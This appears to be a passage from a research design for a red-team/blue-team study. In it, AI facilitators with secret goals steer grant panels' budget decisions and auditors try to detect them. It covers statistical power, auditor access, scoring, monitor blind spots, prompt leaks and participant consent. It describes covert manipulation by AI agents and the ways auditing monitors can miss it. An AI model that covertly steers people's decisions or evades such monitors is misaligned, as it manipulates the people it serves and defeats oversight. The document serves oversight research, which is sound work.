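The gray team must also confirm that the secret goals changed decisions. If they didn't, a missed detection isn't evidence that the blue team would miss steering that works.

The comparison with no-goal facilitators is essential. The 15.3-point change in the DISARM study may overstate the agent's influence, because the researchers offered people topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This affected both groups, so it doesn't undermine the 12-point difference between them. But the study had no honest agent, so the researchers couldn't measure how far beliefs would have moved anyway.

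In the grants study, the outcome is the chosen company's share of the budget. Suppose shares have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the correlation between panels run by the same facilitator is 0.05. With 62 secret-goal and 100 no-goal facilitators running 50 panels each, the researchers would have 80% power to detect an average shift of about 2 points.

But an average can hide failed attempts. With 50 panels per facilitator, the researchers could reliably measure only shifts of about 6 points or more, so they can't confirm that every secret-goal facilitator succeeded. They can group the facilitators by style or by who wrote their instructions, and report the blue team's detection results alongside each group's average shift. A blue team that catches only the groups with the largest shifts could still be useful, because those groups do the most damage.

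### What the blue team receives

The blue team receives bundles of 1, 10 or 50 meetings run by the same facilitator. The table shows how often a simple statistical test would detect steering. The calculation uses the earlier example of a lean one-fifth the size of the noise, with 20 messages per meeting and a within-meeting correlation of 0.05.

| Meetings in bundle | Expected signal | Detected at a 5% false positive rate | Detected at a 1% false positive rate |
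|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 53% | 29% |
| 50 | 4.5 | Over 99% | 97% |

These figures are for an auditor who knows the fair baseline and which company to test. The researchers can measure the actual lean in their meetings, recalculate the table and plot the blue team's results against it. If the blue team does better than the test on a single meeting, it is probably using evidence that message ratings don't capture, such as an omitted objection. If its results barely improve between 10 and 50 meetings, it is probably failing to combine the evidence.

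The blue team should also work at several levels of access:

1. The transcripts, with each project's partner company marked.
2. The transcripts plus the applications, the reviewers' earlier rankings and the final budgets.
3. All of these plus a copy of the facilitator for replays, without its private instruction being visible.

Taylor and colleagues gave the same blue team more access in a second phase. That resembles a real investigation, but the team also had more time, so the added access may not explain all of the improvement. Randomly assigning auditors to access levels avoids this problem. No auditor should examine the same facilitator twice, because a suspicion formed with one bundle would influence the next verdict.

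Three bundle sizes and three levels of access make nine combinations, so auditing all 162 facilitators once under each takes 1,458 audits. AI auditors can do them all. People could audit each facilitator under just one combination, which would take 243 hours at 90 minutes per audit. A bundle of 50 meetings contains more than 33 hours of discussion, so human auditors will need software to search and summarize it.

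The researchers should decide what to tell the auditors about how common steering is. Shenoy and colleagues told theirs that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, which was close to the truth. Auditors who expect steering in half of cases may accuse more readily than those who expect it in one in 100. To test this, the researchers could give some auditors a set in which only 10% of the facilitators are steering, tell them so, and see whether their error rates change.

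### Scoring the answers

For each bundle, the auditor gives the probability that the facilitator favours one company, names the company and cites up to five pieces of evidence. The gray team scores these separately.

The researchers should set the threshold for the verdict before the study starts, because it can greatly change the results. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, counting every score of at least 54% as an accusation caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. A threshold of 30% caught 82% of the sabotage but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest work. The researchers should also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

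A guess at the company has a one-in-three chance of being right. Suppose the blue team flags 50 of the 62 secret-goal facilitators and names the right company for 30 of them. Its detection rate is 81%, but only 48% if it must also name the right company. Guessing would have given about 17 correct names, so the blue team does better than chance, but 20 of its 50 accusations would still send an investigator after the wrong company.

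To score the evidence, the gray team needs a record of what the facilitator was trying to do. Before each reply, the DISARM agent chose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and the researchers used this plan to label the reply. They had also tried a language-model classifier, but it agreed with the human labels at close to the chance rate. Steering facilitators can log their plans the same way, provided neither the reviewers nor the blue team can see them. A plan doesn't prove that a tactic worked, and a facilitator whose bias comes from training may not describe that bias in its plan, so the gray team should also accept evidence that a replay supports.

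Incorrect evidence should count against the auditor, who could otherwise win by listing every odd moment in the meeting. Taylor and colleagues also had a referee rate how clearly the blue team's evidence supported each accusation, and the blue team needed a rating of at least 4 out of 7 to win. This requirement makes sense for a foundation that may have to justify cancelling a contract.

An auditor can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' sabotaged projects, an auditor correctly identified the method but put the chance of sabotage below 50%. A single score combining the verdict and the evidence would not show that the auditor had found the problem but judged it innocent.

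### How many facilitators the study needs

The number of facilitators determines how precise the detection rate is. To estimate a rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the researchers need:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62 steering facilitators

If the true rate is closer to 50%, the same sample of 62 gives a margin of error of about 12 points. Both margins apply to a single bundle size and level of access.

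More messages can't make up for having fewer facilitators in this calculation. A single facilitator might send 1,000 messages over 50 meetings, but they all come from the same instructions and goal, so they show only whether the blue team can catch that one facilitator. For the same reason, repeated audits help less than their number suggests. If three auditors examine each of the 62 facilitators, they produce 186 verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on the same facilitator, these are equivalent to only 93 independent verdicts, and the margin is about 8 points instead of the 6 that 186 independent verdicts would give.

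Estimating the false positive rate requires a larger sample. If the blue team accuses none of 100 honest facilitators, its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%. If 1% of facilitators steer and the blue team catches 80% of them, a 3% false positive rate means a precision of about 21%, so nearly four out of five accusations could be false. No false alarms among 300 honest facilitators would rule out rates above about 1%, which raises the lowest plausible precision to about 45%.

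These numbers make a full study with people expensive. Adding 30 declared-goal facilitators to the other 162 brings the total to 9,600 meetings. With five people in each 40-minute meeting, that comes to 32,000 hours, or $448,000 at the $14 an hour that the DISARM researchers paid. A research team could instead use agents as reviewers in the full study and run a smaller one with people. To detect a 5-point shift in budgets, the team would need about 142 human panels in each of the secret-goal and no-goal conditions, provided the panels are spread over many facilitators. That is 1,420 people and about $13,000 in pay.

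### What can spoil the result

**Simulated reviewers may not react like people.** Agents may be too alike, as in *TeleTwin*, and may lack the social habits that affect real meetings. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study said they were more polite to Lisa because their partner was watching, and some softened their own position when Lisa took their side. If a facilitator shifts budgets by 12 points among agents but only 2 among people, the blue team's success with agent panels may be weak evidence of how it would do with human ones.

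**An AI auditor may share the group's blind spots.** Ju and colleagues' monitor ran on the same model as the honest agents, so an argument that persuaded them may also have looked reasonable to the monitor. The new study should use facilitators, reviewers and AI auditors from several model families, and compare how well each auditor judges models from its own family and from others.

**The prompt may leak into the chat.** In Ju and colleagues' debates, one honest agent was privately instructed to be extremely suggestible, and it began an argument by telling the others it was "extremely suggestible". If a facilitator reveals its goal like this, the blue team can succeed just by searching for the phrase. Leaks can also be subtler. For example, facilitators with secret goals could write longer messages. The gray team can search the transcripts for wording from the prompts and train a simple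 classifier on features such as message length and punctuation. If the classifier can tell the conditions apart, the researchers should fix the leak before the blue team starts.

**The blue team may learn the red team's habits.** Shenoy and colleagues told auditors the truth after each audit. Feedback is useful for training, but an auditor who has seen five facilitators by the same writer may recognize the sixth by its style. It is safer to give feedback only on practice cases and to leave some red-team writers' work out of the practice set.

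Results against a red team that does not adapt to the blue team's methods overstate how much steering an auditor would detect in practice.

### Consent and debriefing

A study of secret steering has to withhold something from its participants. Johnson and colleagues had ethics board approval and participants' informed consent, but the participants didn't know that Lisa had a preference. For the grants study, the consent form can say that some facilitators may have goals the researchers won't reveal until afterwards. This warning may make reviewers more suspicious and so weaken the steering, but everyone receives it, so the comparison between conditions remains fair. The form should also say that auditors will read the chat and the reviewers' private rankings, with names removed.

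The researchers should not steer decisions about real grants. Invented projects avoid harm to patients, though reviewers may take them less seriously. Real donations, as in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, are a compromise. The researchers can reimburse any charity that loses money because of the steering. A 4-percentage-point shift in a fund of $7,200 would cost them $288.

The DISARM researchers debriefed participants in two stages. They first revealed the agent's goal and its use of manipulative tactics and asked participants to rate its advice again, then explained the study in full. The new ratings showed how the revelation changed participants' opinion of the advice, but the researchers didn't ask them to rate the original belief again, so we don't know whether the debriefing undid the agent's influence. A steering study should ask reviewers to divide the budget again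 after the debriefing, and perhaps once more a few weeks later.

After learning about the agent in the debriefing, DISARM participants trusted AI assistants in general less on nearly every measure, whether or not the interface had warned them during the chat. Some of that caution may be healthy, but reviewers who had an honest facilitator should learn that it had no secret goal. Everyone should be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing. The researchers may need to delay the debriefing until the last panel has met, so that earlier participants can't warn later ones, but they should keep the delay to days and tell people in advance to expect it.
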